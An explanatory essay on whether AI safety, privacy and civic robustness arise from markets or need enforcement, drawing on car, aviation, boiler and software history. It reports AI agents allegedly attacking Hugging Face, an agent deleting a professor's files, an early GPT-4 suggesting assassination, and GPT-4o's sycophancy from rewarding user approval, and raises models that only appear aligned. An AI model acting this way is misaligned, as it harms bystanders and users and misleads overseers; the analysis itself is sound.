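# Must safety and privacy in AI development be enforced, or do they come by default?

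## What would it mean for safety, privacy or civic robustness to come by default?

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about what makes AI systems safe, protective of privacy and harmless to civic life. Some think ordinary product development, paying customers and the value of a good reputation will lead companies to build such systems. Others think companies will do so only where someone outside the company can compel them. The dispute is mostly about frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the most capable level. It is partly about facts and partly about words. "Safe" and "by default" each have several meanings, and a claim that is plausible under one meaning can be far-fetched under another.

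### The three properties

Safety, in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that over 100 experts guided, means that an AI system is unlikely to cause harm, whether because someone misuses it or because it malfunctions. An alleged failure of this kind is the subject of a lawsuit. In November, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was suing OpenAI after 700 AI agents under test allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight.)

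Privacy is a person's right to control how others access or process data about them. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), personal data enters AI systems through training datasets that contain it and through logs of users' conversations that developers later train on. Someone who once posted about an illness on a public forum may therefore end up in a model's training data without ever having used the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can harm people without leaking their data, by inferring an inaccurate profile of them. They may never learn why a decision went against them.

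Civic robustness is the ability of elections, public information and other civic institutions to keep working when people use and misuse AI widely. The phrase is not standard, and the nearest established term is "societal resilience", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for the capacity of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, takes the resilience of elections to mean protecting their fairness, transparency and credibility, without shielding them from criticism. A typical threat is a deepfake, such as a fabricated recording of a candidate that spreads just before polling day. In a summer 2025 survey of Californians by Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, 8 per cent were "very confident" that they could tell real from fake content online, and 57 per cent were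 "very concerned" about the influence of AI-generated content on elections. An election can still work when many people are worried or doubt their ability to spot fakes, so these answers don't show how robust elections are.

Safety is a property of the system a developer builds. Privacy belongs to people, many of whom never deal with the developer. Civic robustness is a property of institutions that no AI company builds, and it depends on election officials, broadcasters and voters as well as on software. A developer could do well on one and badly on another, for example by releasing a safe chatbot but keeping every conversation indefinitely.

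### Three senses of "by default"

The phrase "by default" comes from discussions of alignment, the tendency of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A contributor to an online forum on AI safety has split "alignment by default" into three theses, from the strongest to the weakest:

- **Ordinary techniques suffice.** Developers label data as well as they can, train with whatever tools they have, earlier models included, and get aligned AI. They need no special methods.
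- **Ordinary markets suffice.** Those techniques may fall short, but companies that compete to sell useful, reliable, non-harmful products solve the remaining problems along the way. They need no regulation and no special coordination.
- **Ordinary government suffices.** Markets may fall short too, but familiar tools such as liability law, safety standards and auditing requirements close the gap. Nobody has to invent an unprecedented form of governance.

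The contributor gave rough credences of 15 per cent to the first, 30 per cent to the second, 20 per cent to the third, and 35 per cent to the need for something more unusual. These are guesses, with no model or data behind them. The contributor gave markets 30 per cent "given" that techniques fail, which sounds like a conditional probability, but the four numbers add up to 100, so they make sense only as shares of a whole. On that reading, the contributor thinks alignment is 45 per cent likely to arrive without any government action. (As conditional probabilities, the same figures would leave about 48 per cent for "something more unusual".) One reader wondered why markets should add twice as much as techniques alone, since the researchers who apply the techniques already have a strong reason not to build something that kills them. Another thought that markets deserved less credit and that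 regulation, which can be slow, is what makes products harmless.

Other writers have given very different odds of alignment by default, partly because they meant different things by "default". The essay *Alignment By Default* put the chance of aligned AI at about 10 per cent if researchers simply go on adding data and computing power and keeping whatever works. Another forum writer put it at about 40 per cent, but counted as "default" a world in which hundreds of very smart people work day and night on present-day methods. The essay counts much of that work as special effort.

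In the wider dispute, a property comes by default if it needs no effort or compulsion beyond what engineers, customers and investors already supply. That covers the theses about techniques and markets. It excludes the thesis about ordinary government, even when the government's tools are routine, because that thesis relies on enforcement, meaning compulsion from outside the developer with a consequence for failing to comply. The compulsion can come from a law, a regulator or a court, or from an insurer or auditor with the power to refuse. Conscience counts as part of the default. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, mostly treat companies as if they sought only profit. They call this a worst case and do not find it plausible, because the people who run and staff companies care what their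 products do.

These estimates all concern alignment, which is only one part of safety. None covers privacy or civic robustness, and confidence that AI will be aligned is no direct reason to expect that companies will delete personal data or that voters will know which recordings to trust.

### Whose safety, and who pays

When an AI system fails, the harm can fall on the customer, the developer or a bystander. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. The professor was the user, noticed the loss and could switch to another tool. In California's case against OpenAI, the harm fell on a bystander, Hugging Face. As PYMNTS put it, when a lab's test agents break into another company's systems, the hacked company pays for the cleanup.

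Economists call a cost of that kind, which falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, an externality. A seller who does not bear it has less reason to prevent it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' owners. Their AI examples include biased pre-trial risk assessment software, which harms defendants rather than the institutions that buy it, and a gradual loss of trust in online sources, which is too diffuse for any single company to be easily held responsible. The loss of privacy for people whose information appears in scraped training data is also an externality.

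An information asymmetry exists when the seller knows more than the buyer about how safe or private a product is. The economist George Akerlof worked out the consequences for used cars in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw them and average quality falls. AI developers know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how their models did in internal tests, and outsiders often do not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes from this that audits and certificates are useful signals because they are costly to fake. A separate problem is that developers lack some information themselves. They cannot fully explain or predict their own models, as Askell and colleagues point out, and a company cannot disclose a danger it has not found.

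In a collective-action problem, each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than an agreement would. Suppose two developers could each spend three more months on testing. Neither loses ground if both do it, but if only one does, the other gets ahead. If both skip the tests because each expects the other to, their relative positions stay the same and their products are riskier. They might want to agree on pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A more hopeful possibility is a race to the top, in which one company's safer practice becomes a selling point that its rivals must match.

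Both selfish and sincere developers can undermine safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds two collective-action problems among frontier developers. The first is free-riding by self-interested firms. The second can arise from a single sincere founder who believes that the hard problem of alignment is solved, dismisses the few outsiders who can see the work, and releases the system alone. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found that about one paper in seven dealt with racing as a collective-action problem. Those papers largely agreed that competition undermines precautions, and differed mainly over whether developers and states could make cooperation credible and enforceable.

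### The part of safety that competition leaves out

An exchange in the comments under Allan Dafoe's essay *AI governance* (2020) shows how these distinctions change the argument. Dafoe argued that intense competition leads developers to cut corners on safety, and that the same pressure can erode anything else people value, such as privacy, if it trades off against winning. He was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and, according to 80,000 Hours, later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

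A reader objected that competition often makes products safer, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and manufacturers advertise their safety. Where competition does reduce safety, the reader wrote, customers have typically judged the extra protection not worth its price. Privacy also seemed a poor example to the reader, because governments had done much of the damage and consumers had voluntarily given up the rest for better or cheaper services. The reader still expected competition to make AI less safe, but because an unsafe AI system can harm third parties. If advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, AI safety "would not be a big problem".

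Dafoe replied that he and the reader were using "safety" differently. In the essay, the word meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, while the reader meant the safety of a consumer choosing a product. They agreed that competition will encourage safety where it helps a company win. Dafoe therefore proposed reserving the word for residual safety, which is what remains after subtracting the part that contributes to performance. A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing legal citations is improving the product, but one that spends a month checking whether its agents could attack a stranger's servers may be doing nothing that a customer would notice, so that work is closer to residual safety.

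The reply also argued that racing can reduce residual safety even when the racer alone bears the risk. Dafoe described competitive pressure as the slope of a curve that plots a developer's chance of winning against its investment in winning, with its rivals' investment held fixed. The curve is flat in a lottery, where effort changes nothing, and for a developer far ahead of the field or far behind it. Between close rivals it can be steep, and they then shift money and attention from everything else to winning. Similarly, in an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays and only one gets the prize, bidders spend a great deal even though they can lose only their own money. A developer might likewise rationally accept more danger to itself to stay in a tighter contest.

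The reader and Dafoe agreed about where AI competition leads, but the reader thought it leads there only if developers harm third parties. Dafoe thinks such harm makes matters worse, but that a race contains another externality from the start, because whatever raises one developer's chance of winning lowers everyone else's. Making developers pay for all the damage they do to third parties would remove most of the problem if the reader is right, but would leave some of the pressure in place if Dafoe is.

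### From promise to licence

"Enforced" covers a range of arrangements. The weakest is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that a company can break without legal penalty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers committed to publishing safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which model capabilities trigger which precautions. For example, a framework might require the developer to tighten security and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A promise like this counts as part of the default, because only the company's own people, customers and investors hold the company to it.

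Disclosure law comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to meet transparency, copyright and safety obligations. A rule that requires only disclosure penalizes a company for staying silent or lying, but not for having weak precautions that it describes honestly. It addresses the information asymmetry and relies on customers, journalists or investors to act on what they read.

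Liability goes further by making the developer pay for harm after the event, in the hope that this prospect will make it more careful beforehand. It addresses externalities directly if victims can trace the harm, which may be hard when responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so, as Askell and colleagues note, it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. Compulsory insurance adds an insurer that has its own money at stake and can refuse cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that such a mandate might even raise frontier developers' profits, if it averted an accident that would have turned the public against all of them.

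Licensing is at the top, and requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a comprehensive licensing scheme in the United States would normally need an act of Congress, because presidents do not typically create programmes of that size by executive order alone.

The order is only approximate, since a harsh liability rule can constrain a company more than a lax licence. Customers and courts also mostly respond after a failure, while licences and mandatory tests apply beforehand. Askell and colleagues argue that this difference in timing would matter most if AI capabilities advanced in sudden leaps. A developer could then gain a huge advantage before customers or courts could respond, so only checks made in advance would have much effect.

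## Did safety come by default in cars, aviation and other industries?

The reader who objected to Dafoe's essay cited cars as a product that competition makes safer. American carmakers sold cars for decades with little safety regulation before federal standards took effect in 1968, so their history is a fair test of the claim. In cars, aviation and steam boilers, private companies and engineers developed many of the safety measures themselves, but those measures reached nearly everyone only after someone, not always a government, could require them. Software security is only now reaching that stage.

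### Cars

Carmakers sometimes competed on safety. In *Towards guardrails, not guidelines*, the AI company Imbue draws lessons for AI policy from the history of the car. It says manufacturers' safety work took off in the 1930s, when they realized that features such as steel bodies and hydraulic brakes could set their cars apart. Seat belts were harder to sell. Nash Motors put them in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000, according to *Seat Belts*, Ronan's (1979) history for the US Department of Transportation.

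Ford made a much more serious attempt with its 1956 models. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash were standard. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* (1956) lists seat belts as a $9 option, although Ronan puts a pair for the front seat at about $30 with installation. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget for safety. About 11 per cent of buyers ordered belts (Ford said one in seven in a press release), and 45 per cent ordered a padded dashboard. Across the industry, probably no more than 5 to 7 per cent of buyers of 1956 models bought belts.

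Chevrolet outsold Ford, and within months Ford went back to advertising style and horsepower. The industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Ronan disputes this. Demand for seat belts was so far above Ford's forecast that dealers ran short. By comparison, only 4 per cent of customers had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford's sales fell by 25.5 per cent in 1956, but the industry's fell by 26.6 per cent, so the safety campaign probably did not hurt Ford much. It also influenced General Motors (GM), which had said it would not offer belts but was selling them as an option by late 1955. Carmakers competed on safety for a few months, but only for as long as Ford wanted to. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later wrote that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop, because talk of crashes put people off cars in general.

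Buyers were also badly informed. Many thought they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, but ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. They couldn't tell a good seat belt from a bad one either. Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, bought 39 brands of belt in 1956 and found that two-thirds, including some that carmakers offered as options on Chevrolets and Packards, failed minimum standards. The American Standards Association tried to write a common standard, but the attempt collapsed after the carmakers' trade association, which GM dominated, opposed it.

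Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968. The rates below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1925 | 16.98 |
| 1956 | 6.05 |
| 1961 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 3.35 |
| 2000 | 1.53 |
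| 2024 | 1.19 |

The death rate fell by an average of 2.7 per cent a year between 1925 and 1966, and by 2.6 per cent a year between 1966 and 2024. Those averages are too similar to show when Congress acted. Just before the law, between 1961 and 1966, the rate rose and annual deaths increased from about 36,000 to about 51,000. But roads, medical care and drivers' habits changed too, so the death rate alone cannot show what the law did.

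The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. Its study, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), attributes 552,174 of these, or 64 per cent, to federal standards and the rest to carmakers' voluntary adoption. The press release announcing the study, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with the full total.

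The split depends on an assumption about what carmakers would have done without a rule. If 30 per cent of new cars had a device just before NHTSA proposed to require it, and all of them had it two years later, Simons and colleagues count 30 percentage points as voluntary in every later year and attribute the other 70 to the standard. This overstates the effect of regulation, because some carmakers would surely have gone on adding the device without a rule. The method can also understate that effect by counting early equipment as equal to the standard when it was worse. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) points out that states required seat belts before the federal government did, so some of the equipment that looks voluntary may have been compulsory. The 64 per cent figure is closer to an upper estimate of what rules added to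 equipment than to a measurement, though some of the errors offset each other.

Voluntary adoption continued after rules existed. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began its own crash tests in 1995 to encourage designs that exceed the federal standards.

Belts also save only the people who wear them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), belts account for more than half of the 613,501 lives that an older NHTSA study estimated safety technologies had saved between 1960 and 2012. But Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, which used data from 1983 to 1997, found that belt use averaged only about 30 per cent in states without a law requiring it. A law raised use by about 11 percentage points if police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, and by about 22 points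 if they could stop drivers for not wearing a belt. Ronan's estimate that Ford's retreat caused 200,000 deaths over ten years is therefore almost certainly too high, because it relies on Ford's forecast that belts in every car would halve road deaths.

The economist Sam Peltzman raised a more basic objection in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), arguing that drivers who feel better protected take more risks. He estimated that the first federal standards led to more accidents but milder ones, and saved no lives overall. If that were right, compulsory safety equipment would achieve little even when every carmaker complied.

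Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. If belts made drivers more careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would be killed, but Cohen and Einav found no significant rise in their deaths as belt use rose. They did find that belts saved fewer lives than the government assumed. The best evidence for Peltzman's view comes from Formula One racers, an unusual group of drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that they drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, and that safety changes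 between 1963 and 1973 left casualties roughly unchanged. Peltzman, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, now calls the 1975 research "a primitive piece of work" but stands by the idea that people partly offset regulation.

Cars are easier to make safe than AI. A seat belt mainly protects the person who pays for it, whereas the safety measures AI still lacks would often protect strangers. Governments have counted road deaths and miles driven for over a century, but there is no comparable record for AI. A crash-test standard can stay useful for years, while a test for one generation of AI models may be out of date when the next arrives.

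### Aviation

Airlines have a reason to want strict oversight of one another. People who read about a crash may decide not to fly at all, so careful airlines can lose business because of a careless one. Early American aviation companies lobbied for federal regulation partly because the public thought flying was dangerous, and under the Air Commerce Act of 1926 the government began to license pilots and certify aircraft. GM also worried about frightening customers in 1956, but according to Nader, it responded by keeping a rival from mentioning crashes. Carmakers could realistically stay silent because road accidents killed a few people at a time, whereas an airliner crash is national news.

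The 737 MAX showed how this arrangement can fail. Boeing developed the plane under pressure from a new Airbus model and wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to it without expensive simulator training. It added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

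The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In September 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some of these employees had failed to pass on safety concerns. The FAA also made a serious mistake after the first crash, when it let the plane keep flying even though its analysts estimated that MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it.

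Delegation to manufacturers can work. The FAA has used it for decades, and US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the regulator must know enough to notice what a manufacturer has left out. That would be harder for an aviation-style AI regulator, because even frontier developers cannot fully explain their own models. Crash investigators can also usually reconstruct what went wrong with the help of flight recorders, but after an AI failure the most useful records may belong to the developer.

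### Steam boilers

Steam boilers powered nineteenth-century factories and riverboats, and they often exploded. Congress passed a law on steamboat boilers in 1838 and a stricter one in 1852, but the steamboat *Sultana* still exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865, killing more than 1,100 people. No such rules applied to most boilers on land.

In 1866 a group of Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspections and insurance together. Its inspectors examined a boiler, and the company could demand repairs or refuse cover. Because it had to pay when an insured boiler blew up, it had good reason to inspect carefully, and it learned from every boiler it saw. This private enforcement is the best case in these four industries for doing without the state, but it had a large gap because an owner who disliked the inspector's verdict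 could go uninsured.

Law later filled much of that gap, with rules that engineers wrote. A boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and the state adopted boiler rules in 1907. Manufacturers then faced different requirements in different places. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a common code in 1914, and states and cities gradually wrote it into law. Insurers' inspectors did many of the required inspections. Explosions became much rarer even as steam pressures rose.

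It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to insurers. They turned away the worst boilers, and careful owners were probably more likely to buy cover, so insured boilers would have looked safer even if inspections had done nothing. Better steel helped too. Boiler insurers also had advantages that insurers of AI developers would lack at first. They could spread losses over thousands of similar machines and learn from frequent explosions which designs were dangerous. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, their models change every few months, and the worst accident might cost more than any insurer could pay.

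### Software security

In 2001 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* that software is insecure largely because the people who could fix it do not bear the losses. He gave the example of disputed cash machine withdrawals. In America, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, who found it nearly impossible to meet, and banks there grew careless. American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered less fraud. The countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Anderson's theory well.

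Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's example that someone might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer from viruses, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon. Software companies also have little incentive to provide security. Customers tend to choose the product that other people already use, so companies benefit from shipping early and dealing with security later, and buyers cannot easily tell which product is secure.

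The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the manufacturers of most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. From 11 September 2026, they must report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main duties are still a year away, so nobody can yet know whether products will become more secure.

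Software security is the closest of the four comparisons, because AI models are software and their failures can also harm people who don't use them. AI developers have an advantage in that they run many of their models on their own servers and can change them for every user at once. But they cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to particular lines of code and correct them, as programmers often can with an ordinary security flaw. They also cannot recall copies of a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

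### Why the industries differed

Private pressure worked best when the people who bore the losses could refuse to do business. An insurer could refuse to cover a boiler owner, and passengers could choose not to travel. Someone whose website is attacked from a hijacked computer can't put that kind of pressure on the computer's owner or the company that wrote its software. Seat belts don't fit this explanation well, because car buyers were risking their own lives and most still went without them. People can neglect even their own safety if they misunderstand the danger or think an accident will happen to someone else.

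Whether people could see the harm and trace its cause also mattered. Boiler explosions and plane crashes left wreckage to examine. Road deaths were just as visible, but researchers at Cornell University needed detailed reports from police and doctors to show how often injuries were caused by the inside of the car or by being thrown out of it. A stolen password may go unnoticed for months, and its owner may never find out which company lost it.

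Industries learned from accidents at very different speeds. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, although the first had happened more than four months earlier. Boiler owners and engineers took 48 years from Hartford's founding to produce a common code, and the first federal car standards came 19 years after Nash's seat belts. In each case many people died while the industry learned, but no single accident threatened society as a whole. Developers can likewise learn quickly, and with little harm, from an AI agent that deletes a professor's syllabus. Waiting for accidents is a much worse plan for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first serious failure might kill more people than all boiler explosions combined.

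## Which kinds of safety do customers pay AI companies for?

A customer whose AI agent deletes a file or whose chatbot insults someone can complain, cancel or buy from a rival. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to prevent such failures, and they often act on it. They have much less reason to prevent harm that customers never notice or that affects someone else.

### The case for the market

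Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. A newly trained language model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions or with abuse. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Models trained this way also made things up less often. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated that this work made up 5 to 20 per cent of the total cost of one such model.

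Without safety work, companies would be selling models like an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to be helpful and which once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress. Some writers use "alignment windfall" for safety work that pays for itself within a year, and "alignment tax" for work that costs a company more than it earns. The alignment tax is close to what Dafoe calls residual safety.

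The blogger Nicholas Decker argues in *AI Alignment is the Default* that alignment research is capabilities research. Developers train AI to do what people want, and Decker sees no difference in kind between teaching it to write working code and teaching it not to kill everyone. He compares AI safety to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why planes crash. Engineers discover that metal fatigue can destroy an engine, inspect engines for it and go on to the next problem, often without waiting for a crash. Decker expects developers to do the same with AI, and to use some AI systems to watch others. But the comparison supports the default side less than it seems to, because it involves enforcement. Decker himself writes that "we mandate inspections of engines".

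One reader replied that when developers train a model to behave well, they cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what they expect to see. A customer couldn't tell either, until the model had a reason to behave differently. The reader also pointed out that a company could skip the monitoring, save the money and release its model sooner. Another reader thought the real disagreement was about today's models. On this view, Decker is right if today's models already do what users would want and future models resemble them, but the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion if today's models don't.

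Even if Decker is right about alignment, an obedient model can still do harm when its user wants it to, as Decker accepts. Decker worries more about people who direct AI to do terrible things than about AI that escapes human control, and some of those people will be paying customers.

A contributor to an effective altruism forum similarly expected consumer preferences and regulation to shape the values of AI systems more than developers' own morals do, because companies that ignore their customers usually lose out to companies that don't. The contributor assumed that developers can solve alignment's technical problems, and admitted that high training costs might leave customers with few companies to choose from. Because the argument relies partly on regulation, it only partly supports the view that safety comes by default. It also implies that AI systems will be good only to the extent that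 customers and lawmakers want them to be.

Customers and investors can also punish a company for a scandal. Alphabet, Google's parent company, briefly lost about $100 billion in market value in 2023 after an advert for its new chatbot contained a factual error. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, which then cut the company off. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI took its place in a deal worth up to $200 million and that some users called for a boycott. The following day, Americans' uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent and downloads fell by 13 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, became the most downloaded app in the United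 States. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day were signing up the next week, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Most of these users probably didn't expect autonomous weapons to affect them personally, so people do sometimes choose an AI product for the sake of others. But the dispute was widely reported, and they could switch to a rival app in a minute. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) cautioned that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear. The Pentagon was a customer too, and it wanted fewer safeguards. When Anthropic refused, it lost that contract and several large partnerships with defence contractors.

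### What business buyers choose

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers. Consumer companies tend to sell their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive, whereas "Businesses value trust and reliability". Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, found some support for this from an executive at the software company Salesforce, who said that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors.

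Banks and hospitals are also among the most heavily regulated businesses. If a bank wants a secure model partly because its own regulator would punish a leak, some of the apparent market demand for safety is an indirect effect of enforcement.

Kahn concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it was better at the tasks they cared about, above all coding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, began using Claude in its office software because Claude was better with spreadsheets and presentations. Anthropic's executives describe safety and reliability as nearly the same thing. Kate Jensen, who used to run its sales, said many customers chose Claude because they trusted it to do what they asked. But an agent that reliably does exactly what its user asks may still be unsafe for other people.

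Surveys of business buyers give a similar picture, although investors in AI companies ran them. In a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, 46 per cent gave security and safety as a reason for switching models, 44 per cent gave price and 42 per cent gave performance (quoted in Willison, 2024). The gaps are small, and "security and safety" covers both protecting a buyer's own data and preventing harm to other people. The quoted passage also says that some businesses moved to Claude when a new version became the best model available.

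The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, published a survey of 100 executives at large companies in early 2026. The Decoder reported that 78 per cent of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44 per cent used Anthropic's. The firm attributed much of Anthropic's growth to coding, and said that its progress in writing, reasoning and analysis had also impressed executives. According to TechRadar, the intended use mattered most when companies chose a model. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* adds that 65 per cent preferred to stay with existing suppliers where they could, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing.

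A customer's trust in a familiar supplier is not evidence that the supplier's model is safe. The 2026 findings suggest that businesses pay for accuracy, convenience and protection of their own operations. There is little sign in these findings that businesses choose a model because it is less likely to hurt strangers.

### How users' approval spoiled GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too much. Researchers call this fault sycophancy.

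OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, along with changes to memory and training data, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

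OpenAI prepared many versions of the update and tried the best few on small groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that users liked a version called HH best and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI had none that could settle the matter and chose to trust the users' ratings.

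The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

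Public complaints got the problem largely fixed in about five days, probably far faster than a regulator would have. But users' approval had also helped to cause it. People rate an answer in private, just after ChatGPT has praised them, and many enjoy praise that would look absurd to them in someone else's screenshot.

The correction also removed only the most obvious flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged was also too sycophantic. It did not go back further because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened the crisis, but they are far more serious than the joke about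 the cafe, and at first they were much less visible to the public.

By June, OpenAI's head of safety systems was presenting work on protecting vulnerable users, two months before the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged their delusions. Stanford psychiatrists who helped compare the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI made this improvement without a court order.

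Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Customers can now choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, devoted users protested, although only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still used it daily, according to Fortune (2026).

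Experiments suggest that the problem goes beyond one badly weighted signal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to read an AI model's reply to an imaginary quarrel, and 800 others to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a model. In both experiments, people who got sycophantic replies rated them about 9 per cent higher in quality than other participants rated non-sycophantic ones. They also trusted the model more, were more willing to use it again and were surer that they were in the right. Their willingness to apologise or make amends was 28 per cent lower in the first experiment and 10 per cent lower in the second.

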